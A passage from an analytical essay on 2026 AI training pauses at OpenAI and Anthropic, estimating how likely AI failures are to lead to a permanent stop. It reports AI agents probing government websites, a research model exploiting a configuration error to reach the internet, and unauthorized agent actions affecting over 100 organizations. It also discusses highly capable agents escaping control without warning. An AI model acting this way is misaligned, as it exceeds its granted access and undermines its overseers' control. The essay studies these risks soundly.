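|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, including its largest planned run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and some higher-risk training | The pause in higher-risk training lasted several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
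| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | Anthropic plans to start in January |

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

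About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. KQED linked the pause to agents' behaviour on government websites over the summer, while The Straits Times linked it to the configuration error. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said that it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

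The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training without internet access. It had also begun a wider review of its agents' activity after the July incident, and had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions linked to the agents.

Anthropic's delay in November is a different case, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Lifland estimates that the six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay shows that a company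 may pause without a failure, but it provides no evidence about s.

The other three pauses followed failures, and none became a permanent stop. This is weak statistical evidence about s, because even if s were 63%, there would be a 5% chance that none of the three failures led to a permanent stop. Counting each of the 100 organizations as a separate failure would make any s above 3% unlikely, but many of those incidents may have had the same causes, and OpenAI responded to them together.

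Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and neither could stop the other. No government ordered a halt that covered every developer. Failures of this size therefore seem unlikely to lead to a permanent stop, at least until somebody has the authority to impose one.

The pauses may still have lowered p. During the September pause, OpenAI found real weaknesses through testing and repaired them before training resumed. The September incident shows that its earlier repairs weren't enough, but one recurrence doesn't mean they achieved nothing, especially if the later models were better at finding gaps. The number of repairs, even 18,000, doesn't show how many serious weaknesses remain.

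A worse failure might bring a much stronger response. It would have to be bad enough to persuade every government that matters, while leaving people enough control to act. Fewer failures could meet both conditions as systems become more capable. An agent that gets onto the internet today can alarm its developer and still be shut down, whereas a far more capable one might give no warning until nobody could stop it. If so, s would fall as p rose, and a permanent stop would be easiest to impose after early failures, which would be the least likely to persuade anyone to impose it.
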